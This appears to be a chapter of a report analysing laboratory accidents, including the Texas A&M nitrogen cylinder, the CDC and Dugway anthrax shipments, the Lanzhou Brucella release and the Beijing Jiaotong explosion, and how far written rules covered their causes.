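Management of change, which the Hawaii laboratory did not practise, is routine in chemical plants. CCPS's *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants* (2023) describes a sequence that comes to roughly this:

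1. Someone who wants to make a change submits a proposal.
2. Reviewers look for hazards the change could introduce or make worse.
3. They accept or reject it according to the risk.
4. If they accept it, they specify precautions, and somebody puts these in place.
5. The organisation updates its procedures and training and informs the people affected.

A management of change procedure works only if people recognise that they are making a change. Morton International, a dye maker in New Jersey, had such a procedure, but in 1990 it began adding one ingredient all at once instead of in four portions, and in 1996 it enlarged the batch. According to the European Commission's review, neither change went through the procedure. The parent company's researchers had found that the dye decomposed violently when it got hot enough, but the plant was never told. In 1998 an explosion injured nine people.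 Temperatures had been hard to control in eight of 32 earlier batches.

The same review covered 90 accidents and found that at least seven companies had no management of change procedure. That number seems low, but many of the accident reports were short and may not have mentioned whether the company had one.

US law requires management of change only for processes with certain listed chemicals or large amounts of flammable material. Most laboratories fall far below these thresholds. Even T2's reactor was outside the rule during the step in which it exploded, because the mixture did not meet OSHA's definition of a flammable liquid and contained no listed chemical.

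This system, like industrial hazard analysis, fits research poorly. A researcher may change a procedure several times a day, often to see what happens, and may understand the chemistry better than any available reviewer. If every change needs a form, people will probably stop calling their adjustments changes.

Langerman proposes approving a range of routine changes in advance. For example, a laboratory might allow temperatures up to 130°C, raised by no more than 10°C at a time, and any solvent on an agreed list. A student who wanted to use another solvent would write a short proposal covering the reason, the effect on safety and any changes to the procedure, and the professor would have to approve it. He argues that this would not slow research much, but gives no data.

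This compromise seems sensible, and software could check most of it, but somebody has to choose the right quantities to limit. At Minnesota, a list of solvents would at least have prompted a conversation. At T2, a limit of 380°F based on the chemist's tests would have been correct, but no written limit could have restored the cooling once it failed.

Some companies have adapted the system for research. Bischof's *New Software Tools for Managing Change in a Laboratory Environment* (2018) describes how Chevron Phillips Chemical put all its research sites under one scheme, with separate processes for changes in personnel, chemicals, laboratory hazards, control software and equipment. Universities seem to be further behind. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* cites a comparison in which fewer than half of industrial researchers (43%) used risk assessment methods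 before experiments, against 18% of academics.

### Improvisation that prevents accidents

Banning improvisation would also be dangerous, because no procedure covers every emergency. The Texas Tech professor was improvising when he divided an oversized batch of explosive into small portions, and doing so probably made the laboratory safer.

Langerman describes an improvised repair that went wrong. A stirrer had seized in the neck of a glass flask full of hot flammable solvent and a metal alloy that ignites in air. When a technician tried to free it, the flask broke, and the fire destroyed part of the laboratory. This kind of failure was well known, but there was no written procedure for it. Any repair would therefore have been improvised, but it would have been much better to let the flask cool first.

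Before changing a procedure to get around an obstacle, a researcher or AI agent could ask whether the change reduces the energy and material that could escape if they are wrong about its safety. Cooling a flask usually does, but enlarging a batch doesn't, and reaching into a hood puts a person closer to the danger. This test is only a rough guide. Stopping, for example, is safe only if the mixture stays stable when left alone. At T2 Laboratories, the heating was already off when the operator called for help, but the reaction was producing its own heat.

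Bringing past incidents under control can also make people overconfident about the next one. T2's staff dealt with the early runaways and came to expect that the engineer could control any later one. At a Nippon Shokubai plant in Japan, workers had stopped earlier unwanted reactions by spraying water. In 2012, they tried this on an overheating tank of acrylic acid, but the tank exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people. After a similar incident in 1994, the company had fitted continuous temperature monitoring only to tanks that received particularly hot liquid, which did not include this one.

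## Changes in equipment, chemicals and cultures that nobody noticed

Laboratories have places that nobody monitors, like the tank at Nippon Shokubai. Nobody can look inside every vessel before every step, so people rely on labels, logbooks, gauge readings, inspection reports and memory to know what the laboratory contains. This information is sometimes wrong from the start, but more often it becomes outdated when the laboratory changes.

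Someone may alter equipment without telling anyone, or a chemical may slowly turn into something else on the shelf. A reaction can make an unintended product. Barriers wear out, as the corroded cooling surface did in Langerman's pilot plant. Laboratories test for some of these changes, but the tests can be too weak to find them. In a robotic laboratory, any of these changes can make the software's state estimate wrong, and a guard that relies on that estimate may then approve a dangerous action.

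### A nitrogen cylinder with no way to vent

At about 3 am one day in January 2006, a liquid nitrogen cylinder burst in a chemistry laboratory at Texas A&M University. The building was empty, so nobody was injured. Orzel (2006), in *Don't Try This at Home*, quotes an engineer's description of the damage. The bottom of the cylinder blew out, and the rest shot through the concrete ceiling, leaving a neat hole 20 inches (about 50 cm) across, and struck two water mains in the room above. The explosion also pushed the laboratory's remaining walls several inches off their foundations.

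Liquid nitrogen boils at −196°C. Even a well-insulated cylinder lets in some heat, so the liquid keeps boiling. At room temperature, the gas takes up about 700 times as much space as the liquid. A pressure relief valve normally lets out the excess gas, which also carries heat away and keeps the remaining liquid cold. If the valve sticks, a rupture disk like the one at T2 should open instead. If neither can open, the pressure keeps rising until the metal fails.

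According to CCPS's *Liquefied Gas Cylinder Failure* (2006), an unknown person had at some point replaced both of this cylinder's pressure-relief devices with brass plugs, which could not open. The cylinder may have stayed intact because an old gasket leaked enough gas to keep the pressure down. About twelve hours before the explosion, somebody replaced the gasket and refilled the cylinder. The new gasket sealed it completely, and it burst when the pressure inside rose above 1,000 psi (69 bar). CCPS estimated the force at 250,000 pounds, roughly the weight of 113 tonnes.

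Replacing the leaking gasket was a sensible repair, and a reviewer would probably have approved it, because everyone assumed that the cylinder still had its relief devices. Those devices were missing, and the leak had been releasing pressure in their place, so fixing only the gasket made the cylinder dangerous.

Nobody knows how long the plugs had been there. *Explosion in the Chemistry Building* (cohibasymas, 2010), a forum thread that reproduces a column by the chemist Derek Lowe, dates the cylinder to about 1980, so people may have been wrong about it for years before the last twelve hours. This is weak evidence, but the plugs were clearly not new. Anyone who knew what fittings should have been there could have spotted the plugs by looking, and the refill was the last good opportunity to do so.

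Argonne National Laboratory's *Compilation of Pressure-Related Incident Summaries* (2016), which covers 238 incidents, wrongly dates the explosion to December 2006, the month CCPS published its bulletin.

### Valves that give the wrong impression

The same collection includes a relief valve that failed less visibly. In June 2014, a pipefitter at Los Alamos was pressure-testing renovated gas piping when a digital gauge showed 750 psi, three times the limit. He immediately closed the nitrogen cylinder. A plug in the exhaust port had disabled the relief valve. The gauge worked independently of the valve, so it could reveal the failure.

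A position indicator can be wrong. In November 2014, a mechanic replacing valve handles at the Savannah River nuclear site couldn't reach a screw on one of them, so he turned the handle 90 degrees, which closed the valve. He then fitted the new handle in the open position. Staff found and corrected the mistake by the next day. Until then, anyone who checked the valve by looking at its handle would have recorded the wrong position, and a robot with a camera would probably have done the same.

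In October 2015, an error of this sort killed a technician at the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory in Florida while he and a colleague were removing a flange from a cooling-water pipe. Argonne reports that somebody had left a compressed-air valve closed, so a water valve that depended on the air did not shut tightly. Water leaked past it and compressed the air trapped behind the flange. As they loosened the nuts, the flange, the water or both struck the technician and threw him against a metal support.

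The stored energy was equivalent to about 0.4 kilograms of TNT. The recommendations afterwards included step-by-step procedures to confirm that a system holds no energy before anyone works on it, and instruments that show stored energy during construction, when a half-built system may have few gauges.

### Bottles that change in storage

Some common solvents, such as diethyl ether, slowly react with oxygen in the air to form peroxides, which can explode when heated, knocked or scraped. The name on the bottle stays the same, so laboratories usually add the dates when the bottle arrived and when it was first opened, then test or discard it after a set time. Those dates are only a rough guide, because light and air affect how fast peroxides form, but without them nobody can tell which bottles to worry about.

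Waste bottles are harder to track because several people may add to them. On 14 October 2011, one burst in a fume hood at Texas Tech and threw glass as far as 56 feet (17 metres). The two people who worked in the room had already left. In *Incident Report for Chemistry 332*, the university's own investigation, Martin found that the bottle was meant to hold only waste acid. An organic solvent had probably got in as well and reacted with the acid to form gas. The cap was screwed on tightly and nobody had added waste for two days, so the pressure had probably been building for that long.

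Martin thought that someone had either poured solvent into the bottle by mistake or started using the bottle for acid before it was completely empty. An outside consultant identified a solvent other than the one the bottle originally held, which makes a mistaken addition more likely. The consultant also said the waste containers had no labels showing the type of waste, but Martin reported a waste label on the broken bottle.

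University staff had inspected the room on 13 September and found no deficiencies. After the explosion they inspected it again and made 12 findings, including a peroxide-forming chemical with no date on it. Some of these problems may have arisen during the month in between, and inspectors probably look harder after an explosion. Either way, a clean inspection is little evidence that a bottle filled four weeks later is safe.

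The consultant noted that the bottles had no vented caps. A vented cap would have let the gas out whether or not anyone knew about the solvent.

### The explosive by-product at Bristol

On 3 February 2017, a graduate student at the University of Bristol was following a published procedure, one step of which called for adding a liquid until a yellow colour disappeared. The colour never completely disappeared, so the student kept adding the liquid, far more than the step should have needed. The excess could react with the solvent to form a sensitive explosive.

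The student and supervisor had both signed a risk assessment that identified this explosive as a possible product. According to the university's statement, which Decker (2017) reprinted in *Chemistry Safety Notes*, the student was concentrating on the colour and overlooked the danger. For a time, the student thought the flask contained only the intended product and some leftover liquid, when it probably also contained an explosive. The statement gives no times, but the misunderstanding seems to have lasted hours rather than days.

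The student discovered the problem while removing the solvent. The volume was not falling as it should have, and the liquid was thickening, so the flask had to contain much more product than expected. Chemical analysis then indicated that the explosive was present. The student told the supervisor immediately, and the emergency services destroyed the material in a controlled explosion, with no injuries or damage to the laboratory. The university thought the risk was small while the explosive stayed dissolved, but wanted to act before any of it could solidify.

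A running total of the liquid dispensed would have revealed the mistake earlier. The university called the incident a lapse in concentration. That is fair but incomplete, because the procedure used colour as the signal to stop. A robot given the same instruction and no maximum volume would also have kept dispensing.

The university decided to require a separate risk assessment, with extra checks, for any reaction involving this liquid. This may help, but the first assessment had already listed the hazard, so another may change little unless it also sets a maximum amount.

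### Anthrax that seemed to be dead

Biological laboratories often kill dangerous microbes so that people can study the remains in rooms with fewer protections. A dead sample usually looks the same as a live one, so the standard check is to put a little of the sample on a plate of nutrients and wait to see whether anything grows.

In June 2014, this check misled scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta who were testing a faster way to identify bacteria by their proteins. The agency's own investigation, CDC (2014), found that a scientist in its bioterrorism laboratory had borrowed a chemical treatment from colleagues who had used it on the bacterium Brucella. Unlike Brucella, anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill.

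On 5 June, the scientist treated anthrax and seven other organisms and, after ten minutes, put a small amount of each on plates. The plates were still clear a day later. A colleague in the other laboratory had recommended waiting 48 hours, but the scientist had understood 24 from a phone conversation. Over the next week, the scientist moved the treated material to laboratories where staff wore gowns, gloves and eye protection but did not have the respirators and controlled airflow of the original laboratory.

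The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away after 24 hours, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June, another scientist took them out and found anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the problem if the door had opened.

It is still unclear whether any live anthrax left the original laboratory. The plate held material that had been in the chemicals for ten minutes, but the material that left had been in them for 24 hours. In later experiments, the 24-hour treatment killed all the ordinary cells, but four out of 50,000 spores still grew. Nobody became ill. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, Frieden, the agency's director at the time, told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics to 81 staff and later concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed.

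Waiting 48 hours might not have been enough either, because the treatment had damaged the spores and traces of the chemicals carried onto the plate could have slowed their growth. Filtering was a better precaution. The scientist had filtered half of each sample, but only to see whether a filter would affect the measurements. Anthrax grew only on the plate from the unfiltered half. Published papers had already recommended filtering anthrax for this kind of analysis, and one had concluded that a similar chemical method did not sterilise it.

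The laboratory had also made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out vials of anthrax DNA that turned out to contain live bacteria. It responded with new quality checks and required its head scientist to sign off on such transfers. But those rules were for DNA, and the 2014 samples were protein extracts. The scientist knew that the laboratory always filtered anthrax DNA before sending it out, but assumed that proteins did not need filtering because the borrowed procedure did not mention it. CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* attributes the incident mainly to the lack of a reviewed, written plan for the experiment. A reviewer who knew about the 2006 case might well have asked about the filter.

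### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made the same kind of mistake for much longer. It irradiated anthrax spores with gamma rays to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories, which used them to develop and calibrate detectors. In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland tested a shipment and found live bacteria, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

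The Defense Department first counted 86 laboratories that had received material from live batches, but the number grew as the investigation continued. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. The Washington Times (2015) reported that 17 of Dugway's 33 batches contained live spores, so the certificates were wrong for about half the stock.

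The department's review found that the staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly," according to Inside Defense. A panel member reading only the paperwork would have seen compliance at each stage. The review could not identify a single root cause, but it found weaknesses in the protocols for setting the radiation dose, testing for surviving spores and preventing contamination. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that the reviewers considered the crucial mistake to be the failure to detect surviving spores after irradiation.

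Dugway could have found the problem by counting the test results it already had. Its officials told investigators that spores survived irradiation 2% to 3% of the time, but the investigators found that the figure was 21%, according to BuzzFeed. A laboratory could reasonably treat a few failures in a hundred as bad luck, but one in five should have led it to question the process.

Batch size was also part of the problem. BuzzFeed reports that Dugway gave too little radiation to excessively large batches. If a dose leaves one spore in a billion alive, a batch of one billion spores will have one survivor on average and a 37% chance of having none. A batch of ten billion will have ten on average and only about a 0.005% chance of having none. As with the runaway reactions, a written procedure that is adequate for a small batch can fail for a larger one.

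### What a negative test can rule out

Dugway cultured only 5% of each sample to look for survivors, The Washington Times reported. If a batch contains *N* surviving spores, spread evenly, and the laboratory tests a fraction *f* of it, the chance that the tested part contains no survivors is

(1 − *f*)^*N*

With *f* at 5% and ten survivors, this is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the test would pass that live batch more often than not. The table shows the result for other numbers of survivors. Its last column assumes that one batch in five had survivors before testing, close to the 21% the investigators found, and that each of those batches had the number shown.

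| Survivors in a live batch | Chance that a 5% sample misses them all | Chance that a batch still has survivors after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
| 50 | 8% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The test is almost worthless when a live batch has only one surviving spore, since a pass lowers the chance of live spores only from 20% to 19%. The test has a 95% chance of detecting a live batch only if at least 59 spores survived. It therefore detects large irradiation failures much more reliably than small ones. If four spores survived in a whole batch, as in CDC's experiment, a 5% sample would miss all of them 81% of the time.

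Real tests probably miss survivors more often than this. The calculation assumes that every survivor in the sample grows visibly. However, radiation and chemicals can leave spores alive but slow to grow. If only half of them grow in time, the chance of missing ten survivors rises from 60% to 78%. If the ten are stuck together, they behave like one, and the sample would miss them 95% of the time.

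Testing a larger sample makes survivors easier to detect, but it can't practically rule them out. If a batch contained ten survivors, the laboratory would need to test about 26% of it to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it contained only one, the laboratory would need to test 95%. U.S. Army investigators accepted that only testing the whole batch could guarantee that nothing had survived, but this would use up all the material meant for shipment.

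It would be better to use a radiation dose with a large safety margin, confirm that it works on batches of the size in use, and use the culture test to catch gross failures. The Pentagon ordered standard procedures for both irradiation and testing, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015). By this calculation, the irradiation standard should matter more.

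### Expired disinfectant in Lanzhou

In 2019, a factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou released live Brucella bacteria into the air. It was making a livestock vaccine and used disinfectant to sterilise the waste gas from its fermentation tanks. According to the city's health commission, the factory used expired disinfectant from 24 July to 20 August. Some of the bacteria survived, and the wind carried them towards a nearby veterinary research institute.

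Brucella causes brucellosis, an illness with fever and joint pain that can last for months or become chronic. Nobody connected the factory with an outbreak until people at the institute tested positive in late November, about three months after the release had ended. Until then, people believed the exhaust gas was sterile. By September 2020 the commission had counted 3,245 people who had tested positive, and later counts were higher.

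This failure would have been one of the easiest in this section to prevent with a written rule, because a person or a computer could have compared the disinfectant's expiry date with the calendar. But the date is only a proxy for whether the disinfectant still works. A product can lose its strength early in a hot storeroom, and a check of the date alone would miss that. Regularly testing the exhaust gas for live bacteria would have checked directly whether the disinfectant was working, although a small sample of gas would have the same weakness as a small sample of spores.

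### Who discovered the mistakes

Outsiders discovered several of these mistakes. The Maryland company found the live anthrax from Dugway, and in 2006 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found the live anthrax in CDC's DNA vials. In early 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the far more dangerous H5N1 and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. That laboratory discovered the contamination in May, about two months later.

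These laboratories had an advantage because they ran their own tests instead of relying on the sender's. Such independent checks are uncommon. Dugway sent live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors over about 12 years before one of them exposed the problem, presumably because most recipients saw no reason to test spores that had been certified dead.

Some mistakes cannot be caught by any check available at the time. As early as 2001, CDC sent other laboratories a strain of Brucella that it believed to be a weakened vaccine strain. In 2009, newly available tests showed that it was a more dangerous strain. Even a careful person using the older tests would probably have accepted the wrong label.

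Many more errors have probably gone unnoticed. People discovered the CDC anthrax incident because a door stuck. If the door had opened, the official record would show a successful experiment. So investigated cases can't show how often a laboratory's records are wrong.

### Labelling the factors

The table applies the same sorting questions as before.

| Accident | Causal factor | What existed in writing beforehand | Label |
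|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M | Someone replaced the relief devices with plugs | No known local rule | Improvisation |
| Texas A&M | People did not know that the cylinder could no longer vent | Nothing that recorded the change | Unnoticed state change |
| Texas A&M | Nobody checked the relief devices before the refill | No known rule required it | Missing rule |
| Florida | Pressure had built up behind the flange | Apparently no procedure for confirming that this system held no pressure | Unnoticed state change; missing rule |
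| Texas Tech, 2011 | Solvent got into the acid waste | The laboratory apparently had no written waste procedure | Unnoticed state change; missing rule |
| Texas Tech, 2011 | The waste bottle had a tight cap | No known rule required vented caps | Missing rule |
| Bristol | The student kept adding liquid until the colour disappeared | The procedure used the colour as the signal to stop but apparently set no maximum | Rule followed; missing rule |
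| Bristol | An explosive formed in the flask | The signed risk assessment identified it as a possibility | Unnoticed state change |
| CDC | The scientist used a Brucella treatment on anthrax without filtering it | The laboratory's SOP for proving sterility covered only DNA | Missing rule |
| CDC | Spores survived on the test plate | The plates were clear after 24 hours | Unnoticed state change |
| Dugway | Staff used a weak irradiation process and a weak test | Their protocols specified both | Rule followed |
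| Dugway | Nobody acted on the high failure rate | No known rule set a rate that should halt the work | Missing rule |
| Dugway | Certified batches contained live spores | The tests were negative | Unnoticed state change |
| Lanzhou | The factory used expired disinfectant | The product had an expiry date | Rule broken |
| Lanzhou | The exhaust gas contained live bacteria | Nothing that raised an alarm | Unnoticed state change |

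The label *unnoticed state change* seems right in practice for the anthrax cases, because the treatment was supposed to kill the spores and everyone acted as if it had. A strict coder could object that the spores were alive all along, so their state never changed.

The Bristol case is harder to classify. The published procedure indicated that a small amount of liquid should be enough, so one coder could treat that as a limit and label the excess a broken rule. Another could point to the signed risk assessment, which identified the hazard. But the university's statement does not mention a maximum in that assessment, and without one there was nothing to compare the running total with.

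## How much of the causes written rules covered

Even arguing about whether the Bristol student broke a rule requires a detailed account of the accident, which researchers who study accidents in bulk rarely have. They gather dozens or hundreds of accidents, mostly from news reports and official notices, and assign each accident one or more causes from a fixed list. These collections are a useful check on the individual cases because they include many accidents that nobody investigated in depth. But the share of accidents involving a broken rule ranges from 3% to well over half across these studies, probably because each study defines a broken rule differently.

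### Violations in 64 fires and explosions

In *Current challenges of university laboratory*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) analysed 64 fires and explosions in university laboratories. At the individual level, they counted 105 violations of experimental procedures and 98 failures by managers to supervise. At the organisational level, systematic procedures were lacking in 106 cases and training programmes in 92.

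All four counts exceed 64 because one accident can count several times toward each. The researchers traced each accident backwards by asking why each event happened, and every branch could end in its own cause. The UCLA fire might add three violations, for the short needle, the hand-pulled plunger and the missing lab coat. Readers therefore can't tell from the total how many of the 64 accidents involved a violation. The 105 violations could come from all 64 accidents, or from 30 with three or four each.

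The same accident can contribute to both the 105 and the 106, so the near-equality of these counts doesn't show that half the problem is people who ignore procedures and half is procedures that don't exist. A student who skips a step in a laboratory with no system for keeping procedures up to date would probably add one to each count.

The method may also make the two numbers closer. Xu and colleagues used the 24Model. *Analysis and Countermeasures of University Laboratory Safety Accidents Based on “2-4” Model* (Gao, Xu and Hu, 2025) explains that, in this model, failures by individuals and by the organisation jointly produce an accident. An analyst who starts from that assumption will look for both kinds of failure every time and will usually find them. The figures are still decent evidence that breaches and gaps were both common in these accidents, which the researchers chose as typical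 examples.

### What counts as breaking a rule

Gopalaswami and Han (2020), in *Analysis of laboratory incident database*, reached a very different figure. They collected 128 incidents at universities and schools between 2012 and 2015 from e-mail news alerts and assigned each a direct cause. Procedure violations were the direct cause of only 3%, about four incidents. Improper storage and handling accounted for 40%, equipment failure for 14% and runaway reactions for 12%.

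Much of the difference comes from their definition of a violation, which required that the person knew the procedure and chose not to follow it. Short news stories seldom reveal what anyone knew. Improper storage and handling included dropped flasks, cracked containers and chemicals in the wrong kind of container, and some of these incidents must have broken a written rule. Missing procedures were not counted separately, because the category for lack of training (6%) also covered laboratories that had no appropriate procedure.

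The coders sometimes had little information to work with. In one of their own examples, an explosion at a school burned an 18-year-old's face and hands during an individual chemistry experiment. The database lists the chemical as unknown but the direct cause as improper storage and handling, although its summary of the news story mentions neither storage nor handling.

Most of the recent collections come from China. *Statistical Analysis and Countermeasures of Laboratory Accidents in Chinese Universities* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) covers 137 accidents between 2004 and 2024. Guo, Ding and colleagues attributed 62% of them to "improper or rule-breaking operation", a category that includes both people who ignored a rule and people who made a mistake that no rule addressed. They said they lacked the details to divide it further.

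Gao and colleagues separated rule-breaking from improper operation in their study of 42 accidents between 2015 and 2024. They found rule-breaking in eight of 18 explosions and four of 22 fires, or 30% of the two together. Improper operation played a part in 15 of the explosions but only three of the fires, and nine of the 22 fires involved short circuits or ageing wiring. The 30% figure is probably the most relevant one from the large collections, because it counts rule-breaking separately. But it is hard to know how far to trust it, since Guo and colleagues worked from similar public sources and thought the two could not be separated.

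Other studies use the even broader category of human factors. In *The Proportion and the Impact of Human Factor* (2023), Zhang, Meng and colleagues looked at 90 accidents from 1991 to 2021 and found that human factors were the largest group of both direct and indirect causes in every kind of laboratory. Caixin's *Most University Lab Accidents in China Caused by Human Error, Study Finds* (2022) reported a similar result for 110 accidents at Chinese universities. The Chinese collections draw on public reports from overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Human factors can also include almost anything a person does. The category would cover both the Los Alamos workers who packed the drum exactly as their procedure required and a student who ignored a procedure.

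The choice of classification scheme can also shift blame towards the organisation. Ma, Ma and colleagues applied a version of HFACS to 39 laboratory fires and explosions in China and the United States, and concluded that organisational influences contributed most (*A hybrid approach based on the HFACS-FBN*).

### Canada's compulsory reports

Canada has better data on one kind of accident because licensed laboratories must by law report exposures to all but the least dangerous pathogens and toxins, and then follow up with the root causes. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, analysed 71 confirmed exposures, which had an average of 2.35 root causes each. Laboratories cited human factors in 62% of the exposures and standard operating procedures in 38%.

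The SOP category mixes three problems that the sorting questions used for the individual accidents would label separately. People followed a document that was wrong for the task (*rule followed*), lacked a procedure that should have existed (*missing rule*), or did not follow a document correctly (*rule broken*). Deliberate violations belong under human factors, so a broken rule can end up in either category.

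The reporting form seems to have affected the results. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, found that SOPs fell from 36% of cited causes in 2017 to 22% in 2018, while human factors rose from 13% to 22%. The public health agency had added questions to the form in March 2018, with specific examples of human factors. Balbontin and colleagues thought this might explain the rise, and suggested that laboratories had improved their SOPs after earlier incidents. Both may be true, but a change this sudden fits the new form better than gradual improvement in laboratories.

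### An explosion in Beijing that existing rules largely covered

On 26 December 2018, an explosion at Beijing Jiaotong University killed three graduate students. According to the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Explosion and fire at a university laboratory* (2025), it was the first university laboratory accident to lead to a published official investigation. The Beijing municipal government's report describes a project that looked more like manufacturing than research. A professor had 15 days under a contract to make two cubic metres of a material for treating the liquid that drains from rubbish. The partner company supplied a tonne of magnesium powder and a mixer designed for animal feed.

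The professor had run more than 50 related tests that year. On 23 December, he and seven students stirred magnesium powder and acid together on the laboratory floor but didn't get the result they wanted. The next day they tried the mixer. It worked, but powder blew out of the top, so he had the students cover the gaps around the lid with lab coats.

On 26 December, students came back to repeat the process without him. Less than six minutes after three of them entered the room, hydrogen from the reaction exploded inside the mixer. The blast threw magnesium dust into the air, and the dust exploded too. The investigators concluded that metal parts around the mixer's shaft had made sparks by rubbing and knocking together.

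The Clean Hydrogen Partnership, which keeps a database of hydrogen accidents, wondered whether the group had done the experiment before and, if so, why it had not exploded then. According to the official report, running the mixer wore deep grooves into a plate on the shaft, which left room for the parts to strike each other. The successful run two days earlier may therefore have helped make the next one dangerous.

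Written rules covered many of the steps that led up to the explosion:

| Causal factor | What existed in writing beforehand | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The professor bought and stored the chemicals without approval or registration | University rules required both | Rule broken |
| He used a teaching laboratory and an unregistered mixer | The investigators cited both as breaches of the rules | Rule broken |
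| He took no effective precautions | The university's laboratory safety rules required them | Rule broken |
| Nobody assessed the project's risks before approving it | The university had made this an official duty | Rule broken |
| Staff did not inspect the laboratory properly | The university required regular inspections | Rule broken |
| The group switched to the mixer and covered its gaps with lab coats | No known procedure for the mixing itself | Improvisation |
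| The mixer's parts wore until they could strike each other | Nothing that would have revealed it | Unnoticed state change |

A strict coder could object to the third label because the investigators did not quote the provision about precautions. If it was only a general duty to work safely, it did not name the hazard.

Following almost any of the other four rules would probably have prevented the deaths, although none seems to have mentioned hydrogen in a mixer. The rules governed what came into the building and who had to approve it. A check on the mixer's controls would have come too late to enforce them. The records would not have helped either, because the college's register of research chemicals listed about 30 kilograms of solids and 160 litres of liquids, and none of the substances that China controls because they can be used to make explosives. The laboratory held most of a tonne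 of one such substance, magnesium powder. The head of department had noticed a large amount of unidentified material there and told the professor to clear it, but never asked what it was.

The investigators recommended criminal proceedings against the professor and the laboratory's manager. Han (2019) reports in *Twelve University Officials Punished for Deadly Lab Explosion* that the university also penalised 12 senior officials, including its president.

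### The labels from 16 accidents

This table counts the labels for all the accidents with enough detail to sort. Ten of the 64 factors have two labels, so there are 74 labels in total.

| Accident | Factors | Rule broken | Rule followed | Missing rule | Tacit knowledge | Improvisation | Unnoticed state change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tech, 2010 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| UCLA | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
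| Hawaii | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dartmouth | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Los Alamos | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minnesota | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| T2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot plant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas A&M | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Florida | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas Tech, 2011 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bristol | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
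| CDC | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dugway | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lanzhou | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **64** | **15** | **6** | **27** | **2** | **10** | **14** |

Written rules covered 21 of the 64 factors, about a third. People broke the rule in 15 of those cases and followed it in the other six. Another 27 factors had no rule, but somebody could easily have written one. The remaining 16 had no written rule, and no easy one was available.

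These figures don't show how common each kind of cause is in laboratories. The accidents are in the table because somebody wrote a detailed account of them, and some because they illustrate a particular kind of failure. Several did not happen in research laboratories. Ménard and Trant call such case studies a collection of anecdotes, useful for particular situations but not a sufficient basis for wider safety policy. That seems right, even when the anecdotes are added up.

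The totals also depend heavily on which accidents are included. The UCLA and Beijing accidents account for 11 of the 15 broken rules, and without them the share of factors labelled as broken rules falls from 23% to 9%. In both cases, the investigators were deciding whom to hold responsible, so they had good reason to look for breaches. The Chemical Safety Board can only make recommendations, so it has good reason to look for measures that somebody could add. The two accidents it investigated, Texas Tech in 2010 and T2, account for 10 of the 27 missing rules. The accidents may have differed in this way, but the investigators' purposes probably explain some of the pattern.

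The last column is suspiciously regular. It lists exactly one unnoticed state change in 14 of the 16 accidents, and the other two have possible candidates in the evaporating hexane at Texas Tech and the residue in the syringe at UCLA. Most accidents involve some physical event that surprised people, so a coder who looks for an unnoticed change will find one. The column shows that such changes are widespread in these accidents, but the exact count means little.

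### Accidents that never enter the count

The large collections also have a selection problem, because small accidents rarely make the news. Guo and colleagues' 137 accidents included 19 deaths, or about one for every seven accidents, and the real rate must be far lower. Compulsory reporting shows much less severe outcomes, at least for infections. Balbontin and colleagues found that Canadian laboratories rated 84% of their exposures as negligible or minor. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) reported in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 did not become infected.

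Ménard and Trant could find only partial counts for academic laboratories. The Chemical Safety Board had listed 120 accidents in university research laboratories since 2001, but only those severe enough that universities had to report them. The only proper multi-institution study they found covered 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984. Contrary to the impression the famous cases give, 81% of these accidents happened in teaching laboratories and only 13% in research laboratories. Many of the accidents involved techniques that nobody uses any more, such as sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth.

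Many accidents are never reported, even to a supervisor. In the surveys that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25% to 38% of laboratory workers had had an accident or injury that they did not report. These percentages don't show what share of accidents went unreported, because a worker with one unreported accident counts the same as a worker with ten.

Ménard and Trant argue that blaming victims makes investigations seem like punishment and discourages reporting. If so, unreported accidents are probably not a random sample. People who broke a rule have the most reason to keep quiet, so records of minor accidents may undercount broken rules. After a death, however, investigators search for broken rules.

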